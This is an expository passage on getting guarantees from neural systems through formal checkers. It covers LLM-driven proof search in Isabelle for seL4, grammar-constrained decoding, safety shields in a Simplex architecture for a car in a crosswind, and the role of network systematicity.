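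*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that builds such proofs one step at a time. In each round, it picks up to five unfinished proofs, and a language model with 7 billion weights proposes 128 possible next steps for each. Isabelle tries them all. Other tools repair some of the rejected steps and discard any steps that lead to a duplicate or to a goal with a counterexample. The search then continues from the proofs whose steps the model rated most probable. If the search fails, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

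The system proved 77.6% of the theorems on which He and colleagues evaluated it, while Sledgehammer alone, the best existing method they compared, proved 40.3%. These success rates don't measure soundness. Isabelle checks every step, so what the system proves is as certain as anything people prove in Isabelle, and the system leaves the other 22.4% of the theorems unproved. In a comparison without Sledgehammer, the same model proved 0.0% of the theorems before training on seL4 proofs and 59.8% after it, but both versions were equally sound.

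During failed searches on 241 theorems, the system tried 7.77 million steps, and Isabelle rejected 69.8% of them. About 61% of the errors were references to lemmas or other items that didn't exist in that context. None of the rejected steps could get into a finished proof. Isabelle also doesn't require a proof to look like one a person would write. For one theorem about handling memory faults, the system found a 29-step proof where human experts had used a single compound step, and Isabelle accepted both.

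The success rate fell with proof length, to around 20% for theorems whose human-written proofs exceed ten lines. People had written all the theorem statements. In 23 of the 241 failures, the tools found a counterexample during the search. The researchers suspect that the benchmark had omitted an assumption from the original theorem in these cases, which would mean no model could prove the statement.

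### Writing only what a grammar allows

A language model can also run inside a program that prevents it from writing anything a given grammar doesn't allow. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed output, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest.

For example, suppose the grammar allows only a whole number followed by "mg", and the model has already written "5". If the model gives "0" a probability of 0.2, "mg" 0.3 and "pills" 0.5, the program removes "pills" and raises "0" to 0.4 and "mg" to 0.6. The result will be a well-formed dose, but the grammar allows 50 mg even if the right dose is 5 mg and 50 mg would be fatal.

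Chiatti and colleagues note that every finished output is guaranteed to follow the grammar. This guarantee depends on the program applying the grammar correctly, even when a token covers several of the grammar's symbols, and never allowing a token after which no valid ending is possible. If the model reaches its length limit before finishing, the output may be an invalid fragment.

The filter can also lead a model away from its better answers. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without the filter, its output is valid only 1% of the time after A, but always after B, so about 92% of its valid outputs start with B. Because A can still lead to a valid output, the filter leaves its probability at 90%, and most of the filtered outputs start with A.

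### A shield for the car in the crosswind

A shield is a program that uses a model of the surroundings to replace unsafe actions with safe ones. It can take the place of verifying the network. In the example of the car in a crosswind, a verifier had to prove that the network's output is always within 1.25 of −2x + y, where x and y are the current and previous sensor readings. A shield would enforce this condition instead. If both readings are 3, the output has to be between −4.25 and −1.75, so if the network outputs 0, the shield substitutes, say, −1.8. The proof that the car never leaves the road then holds for any network, even one that outputs random numbers.

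More generally, let S be a set of safe states. In a state s, the shield allows an action only if every next state possible under the model is also in S. If the system starts in S, and every state in S has at least one allowed action, then by induction the system never leaves S. S may therefore have to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A fast car just in front of a wall hasn't crashed, but no action can prevent the crash, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

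Zheng and colleagues propose using shields in a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally acts, a monitor checks for violations of the safety constraints, and a verified controller takes over when necessary. This fallback is essential because a moving car needs an action at every moment, whereas a mathematician can wait if Lean rejects every proof.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. In the crosswind example, the model assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. If it changes by 2, the limit on the car's next position rises from 3 metres to 0.75 + 1.25 + 2 = 4 metres from the middle, which is past the road's edge at 3 metres. The car could then leave the road even though the shield worked as designed.

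A shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. The sensor in the crosswind has a known maximum error, but a shield that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians needs their positions, which usually come from a network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the shield lets the car drive on. Zheng and colleagues expect noisy sensors, partly hidden scenes and unfamiliar conditions to cause such errors, and want networks to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain. The shield therefore removes the need to verify the network that chooses the actions, but the network that describes the scene still has to be verified. Lean doesn't have this problem because everything it checks is in the file.

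### Does the network have to be systematic?

A lack of systematicity in the network, however severe, doesn't make any accepted output wrong. Suppose the language model in He and colleagues' system could help prove that swapping permission c with permission d is safe, but not that swapping d with c is. The system would prove the first theorem but not the second, and the first would still be true.

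Systematicity affects how often such a system succeeds. A model that can combine familiar proof steps in new ways should find more proofs, especially long ones, with fewer failed attempts. A controller with gaps in its abilities would trigger its shield more often, so the car would spend more time under the fallback controller. A less systematic model constrained by a grammar would still write well-formed answers, but more of them would be wrong, since the grammar doesn't test whether an answer is right.

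This affects the guarantee only if the specification requires the system to succeed. A checker can ensure that every theorem the system presents is true, whatever the network is like, but it can't ensure that the system proves every true theorem of a certain kind within an hour, because it can't accept a proof that the network never finds. Guaranteeing that would require either proving something about the network or having a fallback that can do the whole task without it. A checker also can't enforce a requirement that nobody can state formally, such as not misleading the user.
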